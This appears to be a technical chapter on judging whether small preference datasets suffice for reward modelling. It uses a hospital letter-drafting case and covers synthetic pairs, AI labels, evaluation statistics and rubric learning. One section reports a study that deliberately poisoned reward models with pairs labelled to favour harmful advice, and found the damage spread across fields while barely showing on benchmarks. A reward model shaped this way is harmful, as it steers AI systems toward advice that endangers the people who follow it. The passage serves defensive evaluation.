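A consultant's old letters are usually available as further evidence of their preferences. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained a small scoring network on the generator's embeddings without using any comparisons. They generated many candidate texts for each prompt and labelled each one by how closely its wording matched what the user had written. On nine datasets, the network picked better matches than four general reward models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method needs no clinician time, but it relies on people wanting text like their own. A consultant who writes dense letters out of habit may well prefer a plainer draft, but the network would choose the dense one.

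### Synthetic pairs made from embeddings

The remaining option is to manufacture comparisons. Tao and colleagues do it without generating any text, in a method called LENS:

1. A frozen language model turns both responses in each seed comparison into embeddings.
2. A variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses data and reconstructs it, learns to reduce each embedding to 16 numbers and back. An extra term in its loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.
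3. LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results and expands them into new embeddings.
4. It pairs embeddings derived from preferred responses with embeddings derived from rejected ones, and labels the first kind as the winners.
5. A small scoring head trains on the real and synthetic pairs together.

This method assumes smoothness, meaning that if a clinician preferred A to B, then something very similar to A should beat something very similar to B. That is reasonable for small changes. A reward model fitted to 100,000 real comparisons agreed with the inherited order for 93.9% of the synthetic pairs. The formula for step 4 also pairs the winner of one comparison with the loser of another. The assumption is less safe there, because the winner may only have been the better of two bad letters.

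With 1,000 seed comparisons, LENS considerably raised the gold score of the chosen responses. The columns give the size of the training set relative to the number of seeds.

| Training pairs | Seeds only | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| Same data, new text labelled by a reward model | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Reddit summaries, LENS | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
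| Same data, new text labelled by a reward model | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.23 |

The structure the autoencoder learns seems to be essential. Adding noise directly to the embeddings did almost nothing, and drawing them from a fitted bell curve lowered the first score from 1.43 to 0.94. LENS took 0.2 hours to generate its data, compared with 3.6 for the text-based method. With only 100 seeds, quadrupling the data raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, still far below what 1,000 real comparisons gave without synthesis. All these scores come from another reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, a language model trained on LENS's choices beat one trained on the text-based method's choices 61% to 39%, but no people judged the results.

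Tao and colleagues also give a condition on the number of seeds, N. The error from having few comparisons shrinks like N^(−0.5). Imperfect synthesis adds a bias, which they measured as shrinking like N^(−0.26). With unlimited synthetic pairs, only the bias remains, and its ratio to the original error is about 0.37 × N^0.24. Synthesis helps if this ratio is below 1. They conclude that N must be at least 66.

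The proof reverses an inequality here. The ratio grows with N, so it is below 1 only when there are *fewer* than about 66 seeds. At 400 it is 1.5, and at 1,000 it is 1.9. Intuitively, real comparisons reduce the sampling error faster than they improve the autoencoder, so synthesis should become less worthwhile as seeds accumulate. The proof would imply a minimum number of seeds only if the bias shrank faster than N^(−0.5), and it didn't. The corrected condition doesn't fit the experiments either, since LENS helped at every size tested from 100 to 50,000. Both sides of the ratio are worst-case bounds, evidently too loose to show when synthesis helps. For the hospital, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because its 400 comparisons lie within the range where LENS worked.

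### Pairs labelled by AI

A language model can also write new drafts and judge them, for a cent or two per pair. The second and fourth rows of the LENS table show a version of this in which a strong reward model supplies the labels. The gain depends on which model does the labelling. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, using eight times as many pairs raised the score from 1.49 to 1.93 with the outside reward model's labels, but only to 1.77 when the model being trained judged the pairs itself. The score fell to 1.32 when the preferred response was whichever one the model being trained found more probable. *GFRIEND* (2025) has a model reason through a small set of comparisons to produce more of them, and reports results on a par with those from large datasets.

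This approach assumes that the AI judge shares the preferences of the people concerned. It often agrees with them about errors and broken instructions, but much less often about individual taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain when judging for particular users. Larger models did not reliably do better, as a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family in all three domains.

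Some pairs need no judge because their labels follow from how they were made. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) took captions from the web, altered them, and trained a linear head to prefer the originals. The head learned more from these pairs than from the same number of curated, AI-labelled ones. The hospital could do the same by putting a wrong dose into a good letter. This is an easy way to teach a reward model about errors, provided every alteration makes the letter worse. It would not teach the model anything about tone.

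None of these methods adds independent evidence about the clinicians. LENS's output depends only on the seed comparisons and random noise, so it can't contain more information about the clinicians than the seeds did. If clinicians pick the better letter 75% of the time, 400 answers carry at most about 76 bits, and turning them into 3,200 pairs doesn't raise that limit. A mis-click in one seed carries over to all its copies. The extra pairs do improve the fit, because the smoothness assumption keeps the head from fitting chance patterns in the seeds. Error bars computed as though the 3,200 pairs were independent judgements would be √8, or about 2.8, times too narrow.

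AI labels add information about the judge's preferences, which would be the same if the hospital replaced its entire staff. The judge also repeats its mistakes, so they don't average out as a tired clinician's do. If the judge agrees with the clinicians on 76% of pairs, a reward model that copies it perfectly will also agree with them on 76%, however many pairs the judge labels. Adding more AI labels can even make the reward model worse. In a pool of 400 human and 4,000 AI-labelled comparisons, 91% of the training loss comes from the AI labels, so the fitted model will mostly match the judge where the judge and the clinicians disagree. Training on the AI labels first and the clinicians' comparisons afterwards gives the clinicians more influence, although 400 comparisons can correct only some of what the model learned from the judge.

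Borrowed data should therefore be used only in the fitting set. The 100 held-out comparisons must be clinicians' own judgements, and the team must set them aside before generating any synthetic data, because a synthetic copy of a held-out pair would put its answer in the fitting data.

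## Testing whether a dataset is too small

The hospital team's fitted model picks the letter the clinician preferred in 68 of the 100 held-out comparisons. Guessing would do that well about once in 5,000 attempts, so the model has learned something about what makes a letter good. It could have learned this from the 400 comparisons or from pretraining, and we can't tell which from a single accuracy figure.

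### How far to trust 68 out of 100

The standard 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n comparisons is p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n). If a model gets 68 out of 100 comparisons right, the interval is 59% to 77%, so the model could be barely useful or as good as a careful colleague.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that, with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula works worst near 0% and 100%. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, which implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's true accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software provides, or a Bayesian one. For the 68% accuracy here, the Wilson interval is 58% to 76%, so the choice of interval matters little.

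Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 930 held-out pairs, or 155 hours of clinicians' time at ten minutes each. Cross-validation needs no new comparisons. The team splits all 500 comparisons into five parts, fits five models that each leave out a different part, and tests each model on the part it left out. Every comparison is used as a test once, and the interval shrinks to about ±4 points. That interval is slightly too narrow because the five models share most of their data, and the result measures the fitting procedure rather than any one model.

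What the accuracy measures depends on how the team splits the data. If two pairs come from the same patient's notes, both should go on the same side of the split, or the model can score higher because it has already seen that patient. Splitting by clinician tests whether the model can predict the choices of clinicians it wasn't trained on. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which predicts individuals' reactions to texts, uses one split to test new texts with familiar annotators and another to test new annotators. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two kinds of split when a few people supply most of the data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested models on new annotators in three language datasets and found signs in two of them that the models had learned the annotators' habits. Those annotators also wrote the examples, which gives a model more of their habits to learn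 than a choice between two letters does. The hospital can still refit the model once per clinician, leaving that clinician out. If accuracy drops sharply, the model has learned what particular clinicians like.

The interval is also too narrow when comparisons are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrects the standard error for groups of test items that a model tends to get right or wrong together. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. If ten clinicians each judged ten of the held-out pairs, and the model's successes had a correlation of 0.1 within each clinician's pairs, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the interval would widen to between 55% and 81%. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected formula gives intervals that are too narrow on small datasets,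 and they prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy.

### An untrained judge as the baseline

The most useful baseline is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two letters, that has seen none of the 400 comparisons. The team should give it a fair test. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested three LLM judges on scientists' preferences between research hypotheses. The judges sometimes did worse than chance when they scored each hypothesis separately. They did better when asked to choose between two hypotheses directly, because this leaves no room for ties. Judges can also favour whichever option comes first, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which predicts people's choices between websites, runs each comparison in both orders and averages the two accuracies.

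The hospital's judge gets 66 out of 100, two points below the fitted model. To test whether that gap could be due to chance, Miller recommends working with the difference on each pair. Suppose the fitted model alone is right on 16 pairs, the judge alone is right on 14, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 70. The 95% interval for the fitted model's lead is then −9 to +13 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a wider interval, −11 to +15, because it ignores that some pairs are hard for both.

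No other pattern of overlap between the model's and the judge's correct answers would make the model's lead convincing. If the model were right on every pair the judge got right, its lead would come from only two pairs, and two coin tosses land the same way half the time. If exactly one of them were right on each of 30 pairs, the model would have to be right on 21 of those for its lead to be convincing, which means scoring 78 against the judge's 66.

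So the hospital hasn't shown that the 400 labels helped, but its test was too small to rule out a benefit. Under the same assumption about overlap, a team would need about 230 held-out pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead, and about 5,900 for a 2-point lead. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation before a team collects data. Until the hospital has better evidence, the judge is a reasonable default because it needs no clinicians' labels. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* points out that a reward model trained on enough data from the task can be more accurate and cheaper to run, but the hospital hasn't shown that 400 comparisons are enough.

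### Refitting on less data and on scrambled data

The team can start by refitting the model on a quarter, a half and all of the fitting data (100, 200 and 400 comparisons) and comparing the accuracy. If accuracy is still climbing at 400, more comparisons of the same kind should help. If it levels off, they probably won't, and the team would need to find out what else limits the model. Shen and colleagues, who compared the public preference datasets, recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report how much better a model does when trained on all of it than on 10–25% of it.

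Suppose the three accuracies are 64%, 67% and 68%. The differences are well within the noise because each figure comes from the same 100 pairs, so they don't show that the curve is flattening. Averaging over ten random quarters and ten random halves reduces the noise from the choice of training comparisons, and cross-validation reduces the noise from the choice of test pairs. If the model started as someone else's reward model, the curve also needs a point at zero comparisons. A rise from 66% at zero to 68% at 400 would mean the new comparisons had added far less than if accuracy had started at 50%.

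The held-out logistic loss often reveals overconfidence, which accuracy does not measure. A model that gives every predicted winner a 95% chance and is right 68% of the time has a loss of 0.99, while one that gives them all 68% has a loss of 0.63. An accuracy of 68% with a loss above 0.69, the loss from always answering 50%, means that the model's probabilities are far too extreme, which is typical of a large network fitted to few comparisons. But good calibration alone proves little. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, the average error in the model's stated probabilities fell from 18.3 percentage points to 8.6, because the noisy labels pulled its predictions towards 50%.

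Next, the team can shuffle the labels by picking the winner of each fitting pair with a coin toss, then refit and test on the true held-out labels. A small scoring head trained from scratch should average about 50% accuracy over many shuffles. If it averages 60%, something about the answers has leaked into the fitting data, perhaps through duplicate letters. A fine-tuned reward model can average well above 50% because some effects of its earlier training remain after refitting. The gap between the real fit and the shuffled ones then estimates what the labels contributed. If the labels carried no information, the real fit would beat all of 19 shuffled fits about one time in 20.

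Shuffling the labels and comparing against the LLM judge test different things. A scoring head that gets 68% with real labels and 50% with shuffled ones has clearly learned from the clinicians, but it may have learned only what the judge could already predict without their labels.

Finally, the team can measure how much the model depends on the particular comparisons in the dataset. It draws 400 comparisons at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It refits the model on that sample and repeats the process 20 times. If several pairs share a patient or a clinician, the team should resample whole groups rather than individual pairs, as *evalci* does when it calculates intervals.

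Suppose at least 18 of the 20 models agree about 45 of the held-out pairs, and the original model is right on 36 of those, or 80%. On the other 55 pairs it is right 32 times, or 58%. The team could then use the model where the refits agree and ask a clinician about the rest. Checking agreement needs no labels, so the team can also do it on letters nobody has judged. If the models often disagree there, the dataset has too few comparisons for that kind of letter. Agreement is weaker evidence that the dataset is large enough, because all 20 models share the same pretrained features and can make the same mistake. In the earlier experiment with ensembles of reward models, disagreement tracked the true uncertainty only weakly.

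### Coverage of the letters the model will judge

The accuracies so far apply only to letters like those already compared. In the simplest coverage test, the team lists the attributes that matter, such as department, length and whether a medication changes, and counts the compared pairs that differ in each. If only three of the 400 pairs differ in an attribute, such as whether the letter says when to seek urgent help, the dataset covers that attribute poorly.

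A more formal version is connectivity, the measure Pukdee and colleagues use to link errors on compared pairs to errors on the outputs that matter. For a linear score, it is determined by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences in the compared pairs, with the differences scaled to the letters the model will judge. It needs no labels, so the team can calculate it before paying for any. In simulations with 16 items, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, so a low value is a useful warning. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and raising it helped only when the true score gaps were already large.

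With 4,096 free features and 400 comparisons, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the hospital would first have to compress its features to a few dozen. A more direct test is to collect about 50 comparisons of the letters the model will judge, such as drafts from the next version of the drafter. The interval on the model's accuracy would be about ±13 points, which is wide but still narrow enough to detect a model whose accuracy has dropped to chance.

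### Agreement among clinicians as a ceiling

A score of 68% may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often clinicians agree with each other. Only one clinician has judged each of the hospital's pairs, so to measure agreement the team needs a second clinician to judge the 100 held-out pairs, which takes about 17 hours.

Suppose the two clinicians agree on 71 pairs, the same 71% rate as the GDPval experts. A perfect model would agree with either clinician more often than that, so 71% is not the maximum score, though people often treat it as one. The clinicians disagree when exactly one of them errs, while a perfect model disagrees with a clinician only when that clinician errs. If each clinician independently picks the better letter with the same probability r, then r² + (1−r)² = 0.71, which gives r = 82%, so a perfect model would score 82%.

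*TripScore* (2025) uses the same reasoning to correct a model's accuracy for noise in the labels. Its model agreed with people about travel plans 60.3% of the time, which became 68.9% after the correction. With only two possible answers, the formula is

(a + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

where a is the measured accuracy. The hospital's 68% becomes 78%, and its interval of 59% to 77% becomes 64% to 92%. The fitted model may therefore be close to as reliable as one clinician, and so may the untrained judge.

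Published ceilings need careful reading because authors calculate them in different ways. *TASTE* (2026) had panels of five designers compare AI-generated graphics and reports that a single designer matches the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. Its formula counts the designer's own vote as part of that majority, so five people voting by coin toss would score 69%. If the pairs it calls "split" are the 3–2 votes, its figures imply that a designer matches the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. *TASTE* treats a model accuracy above 78% as a sign of leaked data.

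*UrbanAlign* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting the voters on each pair of street images into two groups and comparing the groups' majorities. When voters judged which street looked safer, the groups agreed 81.6% of the time and the model scored 81.8%. When they judged which looked more depressing, the groups agreed 86.7% of the time and the model scored only 68.5%. The model clearly has more room to improve on the depressing judgments, but more votes on safety might still improve it too, since agreement between two noisy groups isn't a true limit.

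The correction assumes that clinicians disagree by mistake, but they may want different things. Asking each clinician to repeat a few comparisons some weeks later would help distinguish mistakes from differences in preference. If clinicians agree with themselves 90% of the time and with each other 65%, the problem is that their preferences differ, and pooling more comparisons across clinicians won't solve it.

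### Differences that clinicians don't notice

When accuracy stops rising well below the ceiling, the comparisons may be the wrong kind. One possibility is that people are missing the differences that matter. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds of choosing one output over another as

η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the gap in value that a person would see after examining everything relevant, β measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first letter. In the Bradley–Terry model, β is always 1 and η is always 0.

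A vote near 50–50 can then mean either that the letters are equally good or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Suppose one letter misstates a dose, and clinicians who checked it against the notes would reject it 95% of the time, a gap of 3 points. If hurried reading reduces β to 0.1, the log odds fall to 0.3 and clinicians reject the letter only 57% of the time. A reward model trained on these votes would give the wrong dose only a small penalty. It would take a majority vote of about 120 hurried judgements to match the 95% reliability of one careful judgement.

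More comparisons don't solve the problem when attention varies from pair to pair. Xing gives an example with three options, which we can treat as letters. Letter A is worth 2 points, B is worth 1, and C, which gives a wrong dose, is worth 0. B and C have the same layout, so clinicians easily notice the error when they compare the two, while A is laid out differently. Suppose clinicians choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority chooses the better letter in every pair, but with unlimited votes spread evenly over the three pairs, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model recommends B instead of A.

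A cycle test can detect this kind of data. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. In the example they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Detecting a cycle that strong 80% of the time takes about 35 judgements per pair, or 105 in total. The hospital can't run the test on its existing data because every comparison involves a different pair of drafts.

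Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared models, Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

This is decent evidence that no single score per model fits the votes exactly. Xing acknowledges that it is weak evidence about attention, because pooling people with different tastes, or different kinds of prompt, also creates cycles. The excess was largest for coding questions, where answers are hard to check, but that result on its own could be chance. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result to p = 0.06. The misfit is also small, about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for noise.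 A team with 400 comparisons has much bigger problems than a misfit of that size, though a small average could hide rare and serious errors.

Xing also proves that votes alone can't separate value, attention and defaults. Any set of values can explain the same votes if the defaults are chosen to fit, so the team needs another measurement, possibly response time. In an experiment where 25 people made 31,854 choices about the angles of bars, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the gap. Letters are much more complicated than bars, so a direct check would be better. The team could take 30 pairs that the model rates as near ties and give clinicians the notes, a checklist and enough time. If their choices become lopsided and mostly favour the same kinds of letter,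 the original comparisons were too hurried.

### What pairwise choices leave out

Pairwise choices lack other information even when everyone reads carefully. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues study correlated preferences, where someone who likes one option tends to like another. They assume that the values people place on the options follow a bell curve in many dimensions. They prove that, with three or more options, infinitely many patterns of correlation produce exactly the same pairwise votes.

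Suppose the hospital has two short templates and one warm one. Half the clinicians prefer the warm template, the other half prefer a short one, and everyone is indifferent between the two short ones. Votes on every pair then split 50–50, just as they would if clinicians' tastes for the three templates were unrelated. Asking clinicians to pick the best of three distinguishes the cases, because the warm template wins half the time when tastes for the short templates are linked and a third of the time when all three tastes are unrelated. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the correlations in general. Their theorem treats votes as anonymous, so a team can also recover some of the correlation information missing from anonymous pairwise votes by recording who made each choice and asking the same person about several overlapping pairs.

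A dataset can also omit how strong a preference is. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example with three prompts and three strategies, where the model can't tell the prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them. The table fills in this example with possible values for three styles of letter.

| Patient's notes | Style A | Style B | Style C in hospital 1 | Style C in hospital 2 |
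|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Style C is the best choice in the first hospital and the worst in the second. But it comes second for every patient in both, so perfect clinicians would give the same answers in both hospitals. Even with infinitely many of these comparisons, the team couldn't tell which hospital it is in. Standard reward modelling picks A in both.

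Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any way of learning from error-free preferences. In the worst case, the best achievable policy is better than the learned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies. In their simplified model of training, a language model chooses among a fixed set of skills. Noise in the preferences can help, because under the usual Bradley–Terry model the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart two options are in value. This only works if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula. The researchers show that preferences can still mislead when the odds of choosing an option are instead proportional to its value.

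A few ratings remove much of the problem, and the number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The hospital could ask clinicians to flag letters they would refuse to send, or to say whether the winning letter was slightly or much better. People rate inconsistently with one another, but even a rough scale would separate 0.9 from 0.1.

The way a team makes its pairs can also break the Bradley–Terry assumption. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the assumption holds when, for each prompt, the winning and losing outputs are drawn independently. Pairs made by editing one output into the other don't meet this condition. They may still fit a single score, but a hospital that adds pairs made by putting a wrong dose into a good letter should check whether accuracy on ordinary pairs gets worse.

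### Narrow comparisons with wide effects

A model can also pass every test on data like its training data and get worse at something nobody tested. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, and they deliberately labelled the harmful answer as the winner. They tested the fine-tuned models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model.

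Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer 99% of the time in medicine and between 55% and 100% of the time in the other seven fields, including personal finance and home safety. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only 5.3 points and stayed above that of the other, unmodified model.

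Held-out accuracy would not reveal this, because the model would get nearly everything right on a test set labelled the same way as the training data. RewardBench 2 showed only a weak sign of it, an 11-point drop in the safety category.

A hospital wouldn't label harmful advice as better, so the control experiment is more relevant. In that experiment, both answers in each of 1,000 medical pairs were sound, and the politer one was labeled better. The fine-tuned model then preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs overall and in 22% of the medical ones, up from zero. On average, it scored sound advice only 3 points higher than harmful advice, down from 37 before fine-tuning. The politer answers also tended to be vaguer, and the harmful answers more reassuring, so the model may have learned to score reassuring answers higher. A test set of polite and less polite letters could not reveal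 this change, because it contains no harmful letters.

Nearly all of these results come from single training runs on one laboratory's models, with test pairs written by AI. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the damaged reward models. On broad, open-ended questions, the politeness model almost never preferred the harmful answer. Still, the control used an ordinary preference, with two and a half times as many comparisons as the hospital has for fitting, and the damage was greatest in medicine.

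The hospital can test for this without many clinician hours. It can take 50 good letters, put a serious error into a copy of each, and check before and after fine-tuning how often the reward model prefers the damaged copy. At the control's medical rate, the model would prefer the damaged copy in about 11 of the 50 pairs. If it never does, the textbook interval has zero width, but the Wilson interval still includes error rates of up to 7%.

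### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The interval runs from nearly useless to very good | Too few held-out pairs | Cross-validate, or collect more test comparisons before more fitting ones |
| The fitted model and an untrained judge score about the same | The labels add little, or the test is too small to show what they add | Use the judge for now and compare the two again on more pairs |
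| Accuracy still rises between 200 and 400 comparisons | Too few comparisons | Collect more of the same kind |
| Accuracy is flat and close to the ceiling | Inconsistent judgements | Stop collecting, or have several clinicians judge each test pair |
| Accuracy is flat and well below the ceiling | Poor features, missed differences or a wrong model of preferences | Change the features, then have clinicians recheck a sample slowly |
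| Accuracy is fair but the loss is above 0.69 | Overfitting | Fit fewer weights or penalise large ones more |
| Shuffled labels work almost as well as real ones | The starting model supplies the accuracy, or answers have leaked | Look for duplicates, then compare with the model before fine-tuning |
| Refitted models disagree about new letters | Poor coverage | Collect comparisons of those letters |
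| Accuracy falls for clinicians left out of the fitting data, or clinicians agree with themselves but not each other | Different tastes | Recruit more clinicians or fit weights for each person |
| Near ties become lopsided after careful reading | Hurried comparisons | Allow more time and provide the notes and a checklist |
| Log odds around a loop of three letters don't add up to zero | One score can't represent the preferences | Separate the clinicians or the criteria, and add a few ratings |
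| The model passes the held-out test but prefers letters with planted errors | Narrow comparisons have changed its other preferences | Add pairs with known errors to the fitting data and keep a separate set for testing |

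## Turning a few comparisons into written criteria

On the hospital's held-out pairs, the untrained judge did almost as well as the model fitted to 400 comparisons, getting 66 right against 68. The team could therefore keep the judge and use the comparisons to write its instructions. A language model reads the pairs and proposes criteria that might explain the clinicians' choices, such as "prefer the letter that says when to seek urgent help". The judge then applies the resulting list, often called a constitution or a rubric, to new letters. Clinicians can read the list and remove a bad criterion, which they can't do with the fitted model's 4,096 weights.

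### From written principles to inferred ones

At first, developers wrote the criteria themselves. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten principles and had a language model choose which of two responses better satisfied a given principle. They fitted a preference model to these choices and to human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. The researchers say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. That can work when developers know what they want, but the hospital team may not know why its clinicians prefer one letter to another.

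Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process and infer the principles from comparisons:

1. A language model looks at one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The algorithm groups proposals that say nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one proposal from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison, and votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
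5. The algorithm drops principles that rarely apply or don't help, ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes, and keeps the top few.

The last two steps matter most. When the researchers removed them, accuracy fell on every dataset they tried.

They tested the method on human choices from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, using 65 comparisons to find the principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices, so the principles could add little. They then reversed every label to imitate people with the opposite tastes. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% with the principles. A reward model fine-tuned on the same small dataset did worse than GPT-4o with the principles. But a single rule to reverse GPT-4o's own verdicts would have done better, at 73%. Using 324 comparisons instead of 65 didn't help, and GPT-3.5-Turbo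 did no better than chance with the same principles.

A principle can fit the data without being the reason for anyone's choice. In three of six runs on the original labels, the list of principles included a preference for verbose or redundant responses. The people who made those choices probably didn't intend this, but a reward model could learn the same bias without anyone noticing.

### Learning criteria from 70 pairs

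Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, check each criterion as soon as it is written:

1. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, reads a pair and the human choice, then writes criteria that favour the preferred response.
2. The model compares the two responses again using those criteria. If it picks the preferred one, the criteria go into a pool.
3. If it picks the other one, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.
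4. After every ten pairs, an algorithm selects a varied core set from the pool.
5. When two batches in a row add almost nothing, the process stops, and the method organises the core set under five headings.

On human-labelled pairs, the first attempt gave the right answer 86% of the time, and revision raised this to 96%.

Step 4 measures variety by the coding rate. Each criterion becomes an embedding, and the embeddings form the columns of a matrix E. For a set of m criteria, the rate is

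½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

where ε is a tolerance that the researchers set to 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Two unrelated criteria have a rate of 1.10, while two identical ones stay at 0.80. Adding a copy of one criterion to the unrelated pair lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, so the algorithm would leave it out. D-optimal design uses a similar determinant to choose varied comparisons.

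The process stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues conclude that the rest of the dataset mostly repeats the same principles. There was some repetition, because the rate fell in the sixth batch, but the formula would make the rate level off even without it. With embeddings of length 1, the rate cannot exceed 2, and adding a sixtieth unrelated criterion to 59 that have nothing in common raises it by only 0.001. The rate also measures how varied the criteria are, and a varied list can still predict people's choices badly. The stopping point is therefore weak evidence that 70 comparisons are enough.

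### What the 70 pairs added

With these criteria, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, while a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same language model and fitted to 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. The table shows the other methods that Xie and colleagues tested. Its last column is for JudgeBench, another public test for judges.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
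|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no criteria | 74.37% | 73.14% |
| Qwen3-8B, five example comparisons in the prompt | 72.57% | 67.71% |
| Qwen3-8B, hand-written prompt | 78.93% | 78.57% |
| Qwen3-8B, Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73% | 76.71% |
| Qwen3-8B, criteria from 70 pairs | 80.91% | 75.71% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B | 78.20% | 73.40% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.50% | 83.40% |

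Most of the 80.91% comes from the judge, which scored 74.37% with no criteria. The learned criteria added 6.5 points, but a hand-written prompt that used no comparisons added 4.6, so learning from the 70 pairs added about two points more than the prompt did. On JudgeBench, the hand-written prompt beat the learned criteria by almost three points. It also beat them on RewardBench 2 when the judge was Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest judge without criteria, gained 0.2 points on RewardBench 2 from the learned criteria, which is less than the variation between runs.

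The other Skywork model in the table scored 86.50%, so the result also doesn't show that large datasets are unnecessary. The judge and the reward models also used different amounts of computation. On RewardBench 2, the judge reasoned through each question ten times and took a majority vote, while a reward model scores each response once.

Two further results suggest that the 70 pairs mostly guide how the judge uses knowledge it already has. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 43.80% to 45.36% with the same criteria. (Most RewardBench 2 questions offer four responses, so guessing scores about 25%.) With criteria learned from GPT-4's choices instead of people's, Qwen3-8B scored 80.54%, almost the same as before. The headings for the human-derived criteria cover accuracy, following instructions, clarity, completeness and faithfulness to context, a list most people could have written without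 seeing any data. Seventy answers carry at most 70 bits, which is enough to select familiar standards for the judge to apply but far too little to train it to spot factual errors.

### When the people differ from the judge

This helps the hospital if its clinicians want what most people want from a letter. If their preferences differ from the judge's habits, the comparisons must supply much more of the information. Findeis and colleagues inferred principles for two users of Chatbot Arena from 9 and 12 comparisons. Each list improved predictions for its own user but didn't transfer well to the other. However, the researchers tested each list on the same comparisons that produced it, so some of the improvement may be overfitting.

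Xie and colleagues check each criterion on the pair it came from, which is a weak test here because even "Prefer the better letter" passes whenever the judge already agrees with the clinician. The most useful pairs are those where the judge, given no criteria, disagrees with the clinician. If that happens on 34% of the hospital's fitting pairs, as it did on the held-out pairs, there are 136 of them. If clinicians pick the better letter 82% of the time, as estimated earlier, and the judge's errors are unrelated to theirs, the judge was right and the clinician wrong in about 54 of the 136. Revising criteria until they justify every choice will produce criteria that fit those 54 mistakes. The team should therefore keep a criterion only if it also improves the judge's verdicts on other pairs.

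Two papers refine how criteria are found. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) builds a bank of criteria, focusing on close cases, where judges that write their own criteria tend to fail. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps only the sets of criteria that reproduce the human choice and uses them to train a model that writes criteria for new prompts.

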